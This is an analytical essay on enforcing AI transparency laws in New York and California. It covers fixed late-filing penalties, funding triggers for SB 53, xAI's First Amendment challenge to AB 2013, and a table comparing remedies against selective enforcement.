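The state can prove that a company missed a deadline without an investigation. New York's office can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its ownership statement or to correct false information in it. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it doesn't need to sue. A full year's delay would cost $365,000. Anthropic took in more than $1,000 every second in the third quarter of 2026, so the daily charge matters less to a company like that than New York's ban on operating a model without a current statement.

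Fixed penalties can work for any duty with a known due date. A transparency report is due when a model is released, which is a public event. Incident reports have no such date, because the deadline runs from an event that only the company may know about. A legislature could get round this by requiring each developer to state every quarter that it has had no reportable incident. A company that hid one would then have to miss a deadline or sign a false statement, and either would be easier to prove than a failure to report the incident.

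Fixed penalties for late filing do not make the filings more accurate. Britain's company registry charges a private company £150 as soon as its accounts are late, and £1,500 once they are more than six months late. But for most of its history, the registry had to accept properly completed forms without checking them, and fraudsters registered companies with invented directors. Parliament did not give it the power to question filings until 2023. A California office that only fined developers for lateness would probably receive reports that were on time but varied widely in honesty.

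### Waiting for the money

A legislature can ensure that its law never goes unenforced by delaying the duties until it has appropriated money for enforcement. SB 53 does this for its public computing cluster. If it had done so for its disclosure duties, they would have begun in July 2026 at the earliest instead of January. The Midas Project would have had no statute to cite when it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and any developer that published a framework in those six months would have done so voluntarily.

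A bigger problem than the delay is that a funding trigger gives everyone involved in the budget a way to block a law that has already passed. An industry that lost the vote on the bill could lobby a budget committee to leave out a few million dollars, which attracts much less attention than a repeal. The governor could sign the bill, take credit for it and strike the money. Edelman's worry about reassurance would then apply fully, because the public would have heard about the signing but not about the missing money.

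A narrower trigger would do less damage by delaying only the confidential reports until the state had hired someone to receive them. The duties to publish could start at once, since outsiders can read what companies publish. Legislators could also let private people sue in any year when the attorney general had no money for enforcement. An industry that dislikes private lawsuits would then have a reason to lobby for the regulator's budget rather than against it.

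### xAI and the First Amendment

If a court blocks a disclosure law, a larger enforcement budget won't revive it. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend the law while xAI's case continues, and on November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn his decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court had not ruled by November 28 and that the disclosure duty remains in effect. It also says that California's Department of Justice has asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law Fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013. That would bring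 the law closer to having a funded regulator, if the fund has money left and the law survives the case.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, a test for commercial speech under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest. California wants an even more lenient test because, it argues, the summaries are factual descriptions of a product. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends.

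A ruling that AB 2013 is vague or takes trade secrets would do other laws little harm. A broad ruling that applied strict scrutiny to compelled disclosure could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in New York or Illinois, but companies there would cite them. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. He worries that repeated requests for injunctions could still switch disclosure laws off and on unpredictably, much as gaps in funding do.

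Another Ninth Circuit decision may be a better guide to SB 53's chances. On November 9 the court ruled on two climate disclosure laws that Newsom signed in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged them, partly over what opponents called their massive costs (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions. But it found that the state probably could not make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of the financial risks they face from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court drew this distinction because a company's past emissions are facts, whereas a climate risk report requires predictions and value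 judgments on a politically contested subject.

AB 2013 looks more like the emissions reports that survived, since it mainly requires companies to disclose what data they have used. SB 53 is more mixed. Its incident reports describe past events, but its summaries of catastrophic risk are predictions, and whether AI could kill large numbers of people has become a political question. A developer could therefore argue that these summaries, the law's most important public disclosure, resemble the climate risk reports. California could answer that it only requires companies to summarize assessments they have promised to carry out, by methods they chose, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. The climate ruling is also preliminary, and the state can still present more evidence at trial.

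The climate risk law failed in court partly because California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about them. If judges applied the same reasoning to SB 53, the state would find a mandatory safety test easier to defend than a mandatory safety disclosure. Legislators chose disclosure because it was a lighter burden on companies, but such a First Amendment ruling might lead them back to the kind of rules that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

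### Which remedies help with what

A remedy can make a law more credible without making officials choose their targets more fairly.

| Remedy | Makes penalties more credible | Limits biased selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on developers | Yes, if legislators release the money | No |
| Private lawsuits | For breaches that outsiders can see | Partly, since officials no longer decide alone |
| Verification of every large developer | Yes, if someone acts on the findings | Yes, by producing comparable findings on rivals |
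| Voluntary verification | No | No |
| Wider whistleblower protection | Only with staff to follow up tips | No |
| Automatic penalties | For missing documents | For missing documents |
| Funding trigger | Yes, but only by delaying the law | No |

More money helps least with selective enforcement. An attorney general with sixteen staff positions instead of eight could pursue more companies, but he could still start with his loudest critic. Allowing private lawsuits would reduce his control over who gets sued, but private plaintiffs would sue the richest companies or the ones they already disliked.

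Automatic penalties limit selective enforcement better because the same deadline applies to an official's critics and allies. They don't work for violations that take judgment to identify, which are also the ones where a biased official has the most freedom. Mandatory verification covers more of those cases. If auditors examined all five large developers every year and the attorney general sued the one with the second-mildest findings, that company could point to three worse reports and ask why he had ignored them. It could do this only if it could see those reports, so the law would have to make the findings public or at least let a judge compare them.
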